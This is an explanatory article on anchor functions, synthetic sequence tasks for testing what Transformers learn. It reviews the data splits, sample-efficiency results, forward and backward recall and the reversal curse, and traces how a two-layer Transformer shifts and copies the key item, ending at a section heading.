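# Anchor functions as tests of what Transformers learn

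## What an anchor function is and how a model is tested on one

An anchor function is a small artificial task for finding out what rule a neural network has learned from its training data. The input is a short sequence of numbers. One number, the anchor, determines which operation is applied to another, the key item. The remaining numbers, called noise items, do not affect the answer. Researchers train a network on many such sequences with the correct answers, then test it on sequences they held back. Because they chose the rule and generated all the data, they know exactly what information the network was given, and its answers to the new sequences are evidence about what it learned. The networks studied are mostly Transformers, the design behind almost all large language models.

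If the anchor is 3 and the answer is the number directly after it, the sequence (12, 33, 14, 3, 42, 22, 32, 20, 28) has the answer 42. The anchor is fourth, the key item is fifth, and the other seven numbers are noise. Changing the 22 to 80 leaves the answer at 42, but changing the 42 to 57 makes the answer 57. Finding a name in a sentence has the same form. In "He is from China, his name is Mike, he likes reading", the anchor is "name is". Arithmetic instructions such as "summation of 1, 16, 17" and "product of 1, 16, 17" also have this form, because one word determines the operation applied to the numbers.

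### Where the idea came from and what it was for

Both comparisons come from the group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that invented these tasks. *Anchor Function* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea in January of that year, and a short version, *Anchor Function for Studying Language Models*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024. After a long revision, the Journal of Machine Learning accepted the full text in December 2025 and published it the following year. This version (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains more fully how to generate the data and why the test data need such careful separation.

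Most of the follow-up work uses a version with two anchors. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used it to study how the size of a network's starting weights affects what the network learns. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended that study. Ali used the task outside Shanghai, at Columbia University, in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026). Ali credits the task to the 2025 study, but the January 2024 text already includes it.

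That first text also gives the fullest list of reasons why ordinary language models are hard to study. A word can have several meanings and can break into several tokens, the units in which a model takes in text, so it is hard to tell what each token contributes. Nobody can write down the function that a language model should be computing. The boundary between training and test data is also blurred. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the "reversal curse", the finding that a model may answer a question in one direction but fail when the question is reversed. For example, a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother may be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This may reveal something about how the model stores facts, or the first question may simply have been more common in its training data, which is very hard to check in a training set of that size.

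The researcher writes the anchor function, so the target is known. A program generates every sequence under an explicit rule, so the test data are cleanly separate from the training data. The experiments can also run on modest hardware. Ali's whole set took about 20 hours of computing on ordinary processors. The initialization study by Zhang and colleagues trained on 900,000 sequences and used a server with eight consumer graphics cards, which is still within reach of a university department. The inventors compare the tasks to mice in diabetes research, which are cheap, quick to study and easy to modify. But many results in mice fail to hold in people, and results from anchor functions may not hold more widely either.

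### The definitions

Write a sequence of n tokens as (x₁, …, xₙ) and the anchor as a. The anchor occurs exactly once, somewhere in the first n − 1 positions, so that something always follows it. A one-anchor function is then

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = g(xᵢ₊₁), where xᵢ = a.

The function g is the operation the anchor stands for. If g(x) = x, the answer is the key item itself, as in the example with 42. The inventors call this the identity learning task. If g(x) = x + 5, the answer for the same sequence is 47.

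Zhang and colleagues also give a smooth version of the formula, a weighted average in which each token's successor counts in proportion to how close the token is to the anchor:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σⱼ [g(xⱼ₊₁) / ‖xⱼ − a‖] ÷ Σⱼ [1 / ‖xⱼ − a‖], with j running from 1 to n − 1.

As xⱼ approaches a, its weight grows without limit and the other terms become negligible, so the formula reduces to the original rule. The paper presents this smooth formula as making learning by gradient descent possible, which seems doubtful. In training, gradients pass through the loss and the network, and the correct answers come from the exact rule, so the experiments would run unchanged without the smooth formula.

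A two-anchor composite function applies two operations in turn. There is now a set A of anchors, each with its own operation g(x; a), and every sequence contains exactly one pair of neighbouring anchors. The key item stands in front of the pair, whereas in the one-anchor task it stands behind the anchor. For key item x and anchors a and b, in that order, the answer is

g(g(x; a); b).

The initialization study uses the anchors 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the operations x + 5, x + 1, x − 2 and x − 8. In the sequence (23, 1, 2, 43, 46, 74, 54, 44, 72), the key item is 23. Anchor 1 adds 5 to get 28, and anchor 2 adds 1 to get the answer, 29. Chen, Lin and colleagues, in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025), compare this to starting from a person in a row, moving some number of people to the right, then some number to the left, and asking who is standing there. The operations need not be additions. Ali assigns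 each of eight anchors a random reshuffling of sixteen keys. Swapping the order of two additions doesn't change the result, but swapping two reshufflings usually does, which affects what a test with swapped anchors can reveal.

Some anchor functions depend on more than the anchor and one neighbour. In the recitation task, the last token of the sequence repeats one of the anchor's two neighbours, and the answer is the other neighbour. The model for this is reciting a poem, where a person hears one line and has to supply the next line or the previous one. To cover all such cases, the inventors write the general form

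f(x₁, …, xₙ) = g(x₁, …, xₙ; {x₁, …, xₙ} ∩ A),

in which the part after the semicolon is the set of anchors that occur in the sequence, and the key items are whichever tokens g actually uses. Taken alone, this form excludes almost nothing, since g may depend on the whole sequence in any way at all. The precision lies in the particular tasks.

### The parts of a Transformer

A Transformer handles 42 as a label and stores a list of adjustable numbers, called an embedding, for it and every other token in its vocabulary. In the two-layer network that the inventors examine most closely, each embedding has 400 entries. These entries start as random values, so the embedding of 42 is initially no more likely to be close to that of 43 than to that of 97. Any numerical order in the embeddings has to come from the training data.

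The embedding of 42 is the same wherever 42 appears in the sequence, so the network adds a position vector to mark its place. Each position has its own vector, which the network also adjusts in training. The sum of the embedding and the position vector enters the first layer. For a sequence of nine tokens, the input is a table with nine rows, one for each position.

Attention carries information from one row to another. The layer multiplies each row by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. (This "key" is unrelated to the key item.) It then takes the dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j, which is large when the two vectors have large magnitudes and point the same way. The softmax function converts the scores at position i into positive weights that add up to one, and the result at position i is the average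 of the value vectors under those weights. The weights are softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ), where Q and K hold the queries and keys and dₖ is the number of entries in each query or key. Multiplying the weights by V, which holds the values, gives the result. A mask sets every weight on a later position to zero, so the anchor's row in (…, 3, 42, …) cannot receive information about the 42 that follows, though the row of the 42 can receive information about the 3. A layer may contain several sets of these matrices, called heads; the inventors' default network has four layers with four heads each.

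A residual connection adds the result of attention to the existing row instead of overwriting it, so the row at position 5 can keep its information about 42 and gain some about the 3 at position 4. The network also rescales each row at this point, which is called layer normalization.

The feed-forward part works on each row separately, so no information passes between positions. It multiplies the row by a matrix that makes it three times as wide, sets all negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original width. This lets the model compute something new from the information that attention has gathered in the row. Attention and the feed-forward part make up one layer, and a Transformer is a stack of such layers.

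After the last layer, a final matrix turns each row into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The token with the highest probability is the output. Nine rows yield nine outputs, but only the ninth counts as the answer, and only the ninth enters the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ,

where N is the number of training sequences and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives, at the last position of sequence i, to the correct answer. Ordinary language models train on a prediction at every position. Here the first eight outputs can take any value at no cost, so whatever regularities they show are a by-product of how the network arrives at the ninth. The last position is also the only one whose attention can draw on the entire sequence. Wherever the key item stands, information about it has to end up there.

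### Three ways of keeping the test data apart

The test data for an anchor function contains new combinations of items that each appear in training. Holding back the items themselves would not test the rule. If a network were trained on key items from 20 to 80 and tested on key items from 81 to 99, the embedding of 90, for example, would stay at its random starting value, and the network would never have been trained to produce 90 as an answer. A wrong answer on 90 would then reveal nothing about whether the network had learned the rule. Combinations are held back in three ways.

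Modular-residue separation reserves some combinations of value and position for the test. If the key item follows the anchor in a sequence of length n = 9, it can stand in positions 2 to 9. Whether a number x may be the key item in position i depends on the remainder when x is divided by n − 1 = 8. In training the remainder must differ from i − 2, and in the test it must equal i − 2. For example, 42 = 5 × 8 + 2 has remainder 2, which equals i − 2 when i is 4. So 42 is never the key item in position 4 during training, and in the test it can be the key item only in that position. The sequence (12, 33, 14, 3, 42, 22, 32, 20, 28), with 42 in position 5, is allowed in training. Moving the anchor and the key item one place to the left gives (12, 33, 3, 42, 14, 22, 32, 20, 28), which belongs to the test.

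Key items from 20 to 99 give 80 values, which with 8 positions make 640 combinations. The rule reserves 80 of these for the test. During training, each value can be the key item in seven positions, and each position can hold 70 different key items. For example, 42 can be the key item in positions 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, while position 4 can hold 41, 43 and many other key items. The test therefore uses new combinations of key item and position but no new key items or positions, assuming the training set is large enough for every number to appear as a key item at least once. The rule as stated restricts only key items, so 42 may still appear in position 4 during training as noise.

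A network that had stored a separate answer for each value in each position would fail this test, because it would have no answer for 42 in position 4. But a network that had learned eighty separate rules of the type "if 42 comes after the anchor, wherever that is, answer 42" would pass with full marks, because all eighty values occur in training. A pass therefore shows that the network applies what it learned about a number regardless of position, but not that one general operation covers all numbers. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the split allows "unambiguous evaluation of true reasoning capabilities" is too strong.

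The inventors raise a similar objection themselves and answer it with anchor-based separation, which needs several anchors. Each anchor has its own set of permitted key items in training and is tested on the numbers outside that set. Together the sets must cover all the numbers, and so must the training answers, so that every number is familiar from its use with some anchor. For example, in a task with ten anchors where anchor a adds a to the key item, the key items 52 to 59 never appear with anchor 5 in training, but they do appear with other anchors. Eighty rules for single numbers would not help here, since the answer to 55 depends on the anchor and the combination of 55 with anchor 5 is new. The identity task cannot use this split because it has only one anchor, so a number withheld from that anchor would never appear as a key item in training.

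Composite-anchor separation holds back whole pairs of anchors. Four anchors form sixteen ordered pairs, and the researchers train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. During training, the model sees each anchor in other pairs but never sees the test pairs themselves. The researchers combine this split with the modular-residue one, so a single training run allows both kinds of test.

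Studies differ in the divisor they use. In a nine-token sequence with two anchors, the key item has only seven possible positions because the anchors must follow it, so the initialization study divides by 7. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, divide by 9 for the same seven positions, so numbers with a remainder of 7 or 8 never serve as key items in their test. The training and test data remain cleanly separated, but two scores on the same task may come from somewhat different tests.

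### What a correct answer is evidence of

The splits test two kinds of generalization. Modular-residue and anchor-based separation test generalization on data, which means correct answers on new inputs for anchors, or anchor pairs, that occurred in training. Composite-anchor separation tests generalization on task, which means answers that fit a designated rule on anchor pairs that never occurred in training. In their 2025 extension, Zhang and colleagues call these in-distribution and out-of-distribution generalization, terms that are common in machine learning but less exact about what is new.

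When 42 moves to position 4, the correct answer is beyond dispute because the rule for that anchor was in the training data. According to the initialization study, a new anchor pair has no natural target. The researchers intend the network to apply the two operations in turn, but no training sequence contains that pair, so a network can fit all its training data and still do something else with it. Accuracy on a new pair therefore measures agreement with whichever candidate rule the researchers designate as the target. They can score the same outputs against several candidates to find out which one the network follows.

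Even a network whose answers all match may not use the intended operations, because the training data fix only the final answer. Suppose the anchors stand for x + 5 and x + 1. A network could add 7 at the first anchor and subtract 1 at the second, and the total would still be 6. More generally, it could add some constant to every first operation and subtract the same constant from every second one, and no test of the final answers, on old pairs or new ones, would detect it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may learn different operations from the ones they assigned, as long as the totals come out right.

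To learn which steps a network takes, researchers have to look inside it. The attention weights show which positions information can pass between, but a large weight does not prove that the answer depends on it. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing something inside the trained network and checking whether the output changes too. In one case, the inventors replaced the first layer's attention weights with a simple pattern written by hand, and the predictions stayed correct, so the finer detail of the original weights could not have been essential.

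Researchers often use these tasks to ask how a network learns from few examples, which can be confused with "few-shot" prompting, where the prompt contains some solved cases and the model continues the pattern with its weights unchanged. Few-shot prompting relies on in-context learning, whereas anchor functions of the kind defined here test in-weight learning, where the knowledge comes from training. A test sequence contains an anchor or two, a key item and noise, but no solved cases, so everything the network can use about the operation must already be in its weights. A reading-comprehension task from the same researchers is closer to in-context learning. The sequence lists four anchors, each with its own number, then repeats one of the anchors, and the answer is the number that went with it. Even there, the network must learn through training to look up the pair.

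"Few examples" can thus mean few training sequences, which is the issue in the identity task, or few trained rules, counted as anchor pairs, which is the issue with composite functions. The two counts can differ greatly. In the initialization study, the 900,000 training sequences contain only fifteen different pairs.

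## Returning the number after an anchor: how few examples a Transformer needs

On the identity task, where the answer is the number directly after the anchor 3, a Transformer needs only about 600 training sequences to answer new ones correctly. Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of network on datasets of various sizes and tested them on combinations of key item and position absent from training. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory, needed about 2,200 sequences to do as well. A fully connected network, which takes in the whole sequence at once and has no attention, failed to generalize. The Transformer had 5.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the LSTM 5.3 million and the fully connected network 416 million. The researchers ran each setting from ten random starting points for 4,000 epochs,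 or passes through the training data.

About 13 quadrillion different sequences fit the task, so 600 is a minute sample, but the network has far fewer things to learn. There are 80 possible key items, and if the program draws them evenly, each one appears seven or eight times in 600 sequences and 27 or 28 times in 2,200. The Transformer therefore learns from seven or eight examples of a number to return it from a position where it was never the answer before. Training is still long, because the network goes through the same 600 sequences 4,000 times.

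### How fair the comparison is

The published settings contain an error. The appendix lists four layers and a hidden size of 4 units for both the LSTM and the fully connected network. Such an LSTM would have about 2,400 parameters. A width of 400 fits the stated total much better. Each layer would then have about 8 × 400² + 8 × 400 = 1.28 million parameters, four layers would have 5.13 million, and the input and output tables for a vocabulary of 200 tokens would bring the sum to 5.29 million. The 4 is probably a slip for 400, in which case the LSTM and the Transformer were well matched in size. The same correction doesn't work for the fully connected network, whose four layers would have to be more than ten thousand units wide to reach 416 million parameters.

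The networks also trained with different batch sizes, 100 sequences for the Transformer and 10 for the other two. With 600 training sequences, the Transformer's weights were updated 24,000 times and the LSTM's 240,000 times, so too few updates cannot explain why the LSTM did worse. But smaller batches make each update noisier, and all three networks used the same learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rose from 0.00002 to 0.0002 over the first 400 epochs and then fell. That schedule may work well for the Transformer with its larger batches but badly for the LSTM. Tuning the schedule for each network would be a fairer test, and might shrink the gap between 600 and 2,200.

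It is easier to understand why the fully connected network fails. Its first layer has separate weights for each position, so training on 42 in position 5 adjusts weights that have no effect when 42 is in position 4. The Transformer and the LSTM apply the same weights at every position. The modular-residue split tests whether a network can transfer what it learned at one position to another, so it is close to the hardest test for a fully connected network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Transformers have a significant advantage in "logical reasoning". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a design that reuses its weights across positions can copy a number from a new position.

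That argument doesn't explain why the Transformer needs fewer examples than the LSTM. An LSTM could solve the task by detecting the 3 and storing the next number until the end, which takes memory for only one item. The paper that introduced anchor functions lists the LSTM's need for more data among its open questions.

### What the theorems cover

In support of their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*. The input in that work consists of T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, together with a set of q positions y₁, …, y_q. The correct answer is the average of the tokens at those positions:

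(1/q) Σⱼ x_{yⱼ}.

Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, starting with all weights at zero, brings a one-layer Transformer as close to this answer as desired. In the simplest case they analyse, training amounts to changing two numbers. One scales the output. The other, C, controls how strongly attention favours the listed positions, each of which receives the weight

1 / (q + (T − q)e^(−C)).

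At the start C is zero, so every position has weight 1/T and the network averages the entire sequence. As C grows, the weight on each listed position approaches 1/q and the weight on the others approaches zero, which produces the required average.

If the first layer of a fully connected network has fewer than Td units, the average squared error is provably at least (T − q)/(Tq(T − 1)), however deep the network is. The input contains Td numbers, so it can change in at least one direction without changing the output of a narrower first layer. But the correct answer depends on every token, because any token may be on the list.

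This limit does not explain the failure on the identity task. With nine tokens of 400 numbers each, Td is 3,600, and a four-layer network with 416 million parameters is about three times that wide. The proof also relies on tokens that vary continuously, while an anchor function uses a small fixed set of numbers. The result for Transformers assumes unlimited training data, so it does not show whether 600 examples are enough. Wang and colleagues leave the number of samples as an open question.

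Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* In their task, the network produces N outputs for a sequence of N tokens, and the input specifies which q tokens each output depends on. They prove that a one-layer Transformer with at least q attention heads needs a number of samples that hardly grows with N. Recurrent networks, which include LSTMs, need a number that grows as a power of N. Fully connected networks need at least on the order of N × d samples, whatever their size.

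When all N outputs depend on the same tokens, there is effectively only one answer to find, and recurrent networks also need few samples. In experiments by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, recurrent networks came much closer to Transformers in this case, while fully connected networks remained far behind. The identity task resembles this easier version more because it also has one answer. The theory would therefore predict a wide gap between the fully connected network and the other two, which the anchor experiment found, and a modest gap or none between the LSTM and the Transformer.

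The theorems describe how the amount of data needed grows with sequence length, but Zhang and colleagues compared the three designs only at length nine. Repeating the comparison at lengths of 18, 36 and 72 would show whether the LSTM falls further behind or still needs roughly four times the Transformer's 600 examples. The identity task also includes a step that both theories leave out. A network trained on an anchor function has to find the relevant position by recognizing the 3, whereas the inputs in the theories list the relevant positions.

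### An operation, or only indifference to position?

A network could pass the modular-residue test just by ignoring position. To test whether a Transformer can also learn an operation, Zhang and colleagues trained one on the ten-anchor task, in which anchor a, from 1 to 10, adds a to the key item, a number from 20 to 100. For each anchor, they reserved the eight key items from 12 + 8a to 19 + 8a for testing. In most cases the trained network did well on the reserved items.

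Training never paired anchor 5 with the key item 55, for example. It did include 55 with anchor 4 (answer 59), 55 with anchor 6 (answer 61) and 56 with anchor 4 (answer 60). To give the correct answer of 60 for the new pair, the network has to combine what it learned about 55 from other anchors with what it learned about anchor 5 from other numbers. The result does not establish what the network in the original task had learned, because that network had only one anchor and never had to distinguish between operations.

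Performance was weaker for anchors 1, 2 and 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the answers for these anchors occurred less often in training because they are near the ends of the range. One can check this from the definitions by counting how many anchor and key-item pairs in the training data lead to each answer.

| Anchor | Key items in the test | Correct answers | Training pairs that give each answer |
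|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–27 | 21–28 | 0 for 21, rising to 7 for 28 |
| 2 | 28–35 | 30–37 | 9 |
| 5 | 52–59 | 57–64 | 9 |
| 10 | 92–99 | 102–109 | 8 for 102, falling to 1 for 109 |

The suggestion works for anchors 1 and 10 but fails for anchor 2, whose answers have as many training pairs as those of anchor 5. One test item for anchor 1 is unfair because the only way to get 21 is 20 + 1, and that pair is in the test, so 21 was never a correct answer in training. This breaks the inventors' requirement that the training answers cover every number.

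Anchors 1 and 10 are also at a disadvantage because the network has to extend the operation beyond almost everything it was trained on with that anchor. The reserved items for anchor 1 lie at the very bottom of the range, and only the number 100 lies above those for anchor 10. For anchor 5, the reserved items 52 to 59 have trained items on both sides. The same is true of anchor 2, so this doesn't explain its weak result either. Perhaps the network learns the order of the numbers less well near the bottom of the range, where answers from 22 to 29 are scarce, but that is a guess.

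### When a fifth of the labels differ

Natural text often allows more than one continuation, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a Transformer on an identity task with inconsistent answers. They combined five copies of a dataset and changed the answers in the last copy from x to x + 1. Each sequence therefore occurred four times with the answer x and once with x + 1. The network's most probable answer was always x, so training accuracy stopped at 80%. During training, the probability of x approached 80% and that of x + 1 approached 20%.

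The loss function accounts for these numbers. If the network gives x the probability p and x + 1 the rest, its average loss on a sequence is

−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when 0.8/p = 0.2/(1 − p), that is, when p = 0.8. Any network flexible enough to fit the data would arrive at the same probabilities on its training sequences, so the result is hardly specific to Transformers.

A second dataset is a better test. The researchers changed the answers to a random 20% of the sequences without duplicating any. Each sequence has only one label, so a network could drive its training loss towards zero by memorizing which sequences have the changed answer. A network that instead gives x a probability of 80% and x + 1 a probability of 20% for each sequence has treated the changed answers as random variation around a rule. Zhang and colleagues report these percentages, but their wording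 is ambiguous. The network has learned the frequencies if the figures are probabilities for each sequence, but it has probably fitted the noise if they are the shares of sequences for which x or x + 1 was the most probable answer.

The January 2024 version supports the first reading. Zhang and colleagues describe the results on the two datasets as similar, which would mean that x ranked first throughout. They trained on 9,000 sequences and tested on newly generated ones, some with combinations of key item and position allowed in training and some with excluded combinations.

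### Recalling the item before or after the anchor

In the recitation task, the sequence (61, 25, 34, 3, 42, 77, 58, 90, 34) contains the anchor 3. The sequence ends with 34, the number before the anchor, so the answer is 42, the number after it. This is forward recall. In backward recall, the sequence ends with 42 and the answer is 34. Zhang and colleagues trained on both kinds of sequence with datasets of various sizes, and test accuracy was consistently higher for forward recall after both 400 and 4,000 epochs.

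They don't know why. The attention mask treats the two neighbours differently, but it doesn't rule out backward recall. Information about 34 can reach the row of the 42, though not the other way round. The row of the 42 can then hold both numbers, and the last position can draw on that row.

Large language models have a similar imbalance with real poems. When the inventors tested GPT-4 on 20 poems, it gave the correct next line for 19 (95%) and the correct previous line for one (5%). In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. The later GPT-4o scored 82.7% when asked for the next line and 34.3% when asked for the previous one. The much smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 75.9% and 38.0%.

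Nie and colleagues compared these with their own model, LLaDA, which learns by filling in randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides instead of predicting each token from those before it. LLaDA scored 48.8% forward and 42.4% backward. The gap between the two directions is smaller mostly because forward recall is worse, though Nie and colleagues present the result as a solution to the problem. LLaDA's backward score is only 4.4 points above that of Qwen2.5.

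Scores of this kind also depend heavily on the choice of poems. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) gave models the first verse of a couplet by one of two classical Persian poets and asked for the second. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 44.5% of couplets by Hafez and 2.6% of those by Saadi. This test covered only forward recall, yet the gap between these two famous poets is larger than many gaps between forward and backward recall. Twenty poems are therefore too few to show much about a model's general ability.

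### How this differs from the reversal curse

A language model recites a poem from its weights, while in the anchor task both neighbours are in the input. The anchor task differs in the same way from the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 further on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed Abyssal Melodies, the models gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name. In another experiment, Llama-1 models correctly answered over 80% of held-out questions asked in the direction of training, but under 7% of those asked in reverse.

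*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversal in this sense requires the right inverse relation, not just a change of word order. For example, "Alice's husband is Bob" reverses to "Bob's wife is Alice".

Berglund and colleagues also found that models can work out the reversed fact when the original statement is in the prompt. The anchor task likewise puts the needed information in the prompt, and its training data includes backward examples. The small Transformer's weaker backward recall therefore concerns how easily a network learns to look something up in each direction when it is trained on both, which is different from the reversal curse, where the model gets no training in the reverse direction.

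*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports a closer parallel, a test in which the prompt states who is whose father or son and the model completes a second sentence about the same pair. When the order was reversed, the 2019 model GPT-2 still gave the wrong name a clearly higher probability. The larger Mistral-7B did better. So small language models can have difficulty with reversal inside the prompt, and the difficulty seems to fade with scale.

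Newer models also do far better than the early results suggest on facts held in the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They took the facts that a model could complete in the original context and asked about them in both directions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the direct order and 74% in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap fell from about nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models.

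Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the link in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in one. However, their facts come from the real world, and a model may well have met many of them in both orders during training. Berglund and colleagues ruled out that possibility by using invented facts. A model could therefore score high on Wikipedia facts and still fail on facts it has met in only one order.

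Controlled experiments support that explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to the order of the training text, and finds that models do learn what an inverse relation means. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models succeed in the reverse direction only if training at some point requires them to predict the first-named item. Even then, models appear to store the two directions separately, with little sign of a shared representation of the fact.

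Other researchers have reduced the reversal curse without adding reversed sentences. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of training data and raised a billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversed facts. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) changed the model's design and overcame the curse without special data or attention to later tokens.

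## How a two-layer Transformer solves that task

In a two-layer Transformer trained on the identity task, attention in the first layer sends information about each token one place forward, so the row for the key item (the number after the anchor) also contains information about the anchor. The feed-forward part makes this row stand out from the others. Attention in the second layer then copies it to the last position, where the network gives its answer. Zhang and colleagues traced these steps in a network whose queries and keys have 64 entries each.

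In the paper's worked example, the anchor is in position 5 and the key item is in position 6. In the sequence (61, 33, 74, 25, 3, 42, 22, 32, 20), for instance, the anchor is 3 and the answer is 42.

### The first layer moves every token one place forward

In the first layer, each position attends almost entirely to the position before it. Position 6 receives information from position 5, position 7 from position 6, and so on. Position 1 has nothing before it and attends to itself. Attention therefore turns (x₁, x₂, …, x₉) into (x₁, x₁, x₂, …, x₈), which Zhang and colleagues call a shift. The residual connection adds the shifted information to the original rows, so each row now describes two tokens:

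| Position | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | 25 | 3 | 42 | 22 | 32 | 20 |
| Token shifted in | 74 | 25 | 3 | 42 | 22 | 32 |

Rows 5 and 6 both contain information about the 3, but in different forms. The shifted information has passed through the value matrix and one further matrix, which can change its direction. "This token is 3" and "the token before this one is 3" can therefore remain distinct inside a row.

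The shift depends on the tokens' positions and hardly at all on their identities. Zhang and colleagues calculated the first layer's attention from the position vectors alone and from the embeddings alone, and the position vectors accounted for most of the pattern. A shift requires the query at position i, Qᵢ, to point in the same direction as the key one place before it, Kᵢ₋₁. The paper's main text has this pairing, but the appendix pairs Qᵢ with Kᵢ₊₁. That is probably a mistake, because it would direct attention to the next token, which the mask blocks.

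### The feed-forward part sets the key item's row apart

Zhang and colleagues compared the nine rows at six stages of the feed-forward part using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the first stage, the rows showed no clear pattern. By the last, eight of them were nearly parallel, and row 6 was nearly perpendicular to the rest. A principal component analysis (PCA), which plots vectors along the directions in which they vary most, showed the same pattern.

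In a further test, row 6 separated from the other rows in the PCA plot only when the input to this part of the network included the shifted information. The separation therefore depends on information brought in by attention, as one would expect if the network is responding to a 3 in the preceding position.

The paper describes the rows at this point as having only two directions, one for row 6 and one for all the others. This can hold only within a single sequence. Row 6 must still contain the identity of the 42 for the model to copy it, so its vector must vary with the key item while staying distinct from the other eight rows in every sequence.

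### The second layer copies that row to the end

Let β be the query at position 6 in the second layer and α the query at any other position. Zhang and colleagues found that the keys point roughly the opposite way from the queries, so they approximate the two matrices, row by row, as

Q = (α, α, α, α, α, β, α, α, α)

K = (−α, −α, −α, −α, −α, −β, −α, −α, −α).

The last position has the query α. Its score for position 6 is −α·β, and its score for every other position is −α·α = −|α|², so it attends most to position 6 if α·β < |α|².

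The paper gives two conditions for this, α·β > 0 and |α| > |β|. The second is enough by itself, because a dot product is never greater than the product of the two lengths:

α·β ≤ |α||β| < |α|².

The preference for position 6 doesn't require α·β to be positive. A positive α·β makes that position's score negative, like the others, while a negative α·β would make it positive and strengthen the preference. Position 6 also attends to itself in the published attention map, which requires α·β > |β|², but the answer doesn't depend on this.

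The two conditions determine which position gets the most weight, but not how much it gets. After division by √64 = 8 and the softmax, the weight on position 6 is

1 / (1 + 8e^(−(|α|² − α·β)/8)),

where the 8 in front of the exponential counts the other positions. Suppose that |α| = 10 and |β| = 5. Then α·β is at most 50, and position 6 receives at least 98.5% of the weight. If |α|² and α·β were almost equal, it would receive little more than one ninth.

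The main text and the appendix differ in one sign. In the main text, the key at position 6 points the same way as the query there, so the last position's score is α·β instead of the appendix's −α·β. If α and β are nearly perpendicular, both scores are close to zero and far above −|α|², so the last position attends to position 6 either way.

Positions 7 and 8 have the same query as position 9, so they copy row 6 too. The mask hides position 6 from positions 1 to 5, so they instead average over the positions they can use. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern a broadcast. Only the copy in position 9 affects the loss.

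The residual connection adds this copy to what row 9 already contains. The old content alone would make all numbers from 20 to 100 about equally likely, and more likely than any other token. The copied information makes 42 the most likely.

### Why one layer is not enough

One-layer networks did not generalize at all on this task. A single layer of attention can find the anchor, because row 5 contains the 3. But at that stage row 5 contains nothing about the 42, so the last position can copy from it only the 3 and its place in the sequence. Row 6 contains the 42 but no sign that a 3 comes before it, so there is no basis for attention to favour it over the other rows.

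One layer of attention can combine information from several positions, but it cannot select a position by the token next to it. Zhang and colleagues explain the failure less precisely, saying that one layer processes each token alone. When they shifted the value vectors by hand, a one-layer network learned the task easily. Presumably position 5 then supplied the value vector of position 6, so finding the 3 was enough to retrieve the 42.

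*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports a similar experiment with language models. Its "smeared key" design mixes each position's key with the previous position's key, which lets attention find a token by the token before it. With this change, one-layer models developed an ability to learn from context that they otherwise lacked.

There is also a proof that one layer is inefficient for this kind of task. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, consider sequences of the form

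(e₁, f₁, e₂, f₂, …, e_k, f_k, ?),

in which every f is 0 or 1, one of the e's is a question mark and the other e's are 0. The correct answer is the f that follows the first question mark, so the question mark works much like an anchor.

The proof involves two people, Alice, who knows the f's, and Bob, who knows where the question mark is. In a one-layer network, the result of attention at the last position combines a sum over the f's with a sum over the e's. Alice can calculate the sum over the f's without knowing where the question mark is, and send it to Bob in a message whose length is proportional to hmp, the number of heads times the width of a row times the bits of precision. Bob can then finish the calculation and read off the right f. Since the question mark could precede any of the k values, the message must contain at least k bits, so hmp must grow in proportion to the length of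 the sequence. With two layers, hmp only needs to grow with the logarithm of the length.

This doesn't explain the failure on sequences of nine tokens. Such a sequence has room for four f's, which carry only about 25 bits even if each has 80 possible values, and a row of 400 numbers can hold far more than that. A one-layer network could in principle collect all the items and their positions in the last row and leave the selection to the feed-forward part. But it would probably have to learn the selection separately for each position, and would then fail the modular-residue test for the same reason as the fully connected network.

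### The training data set the length of the shift

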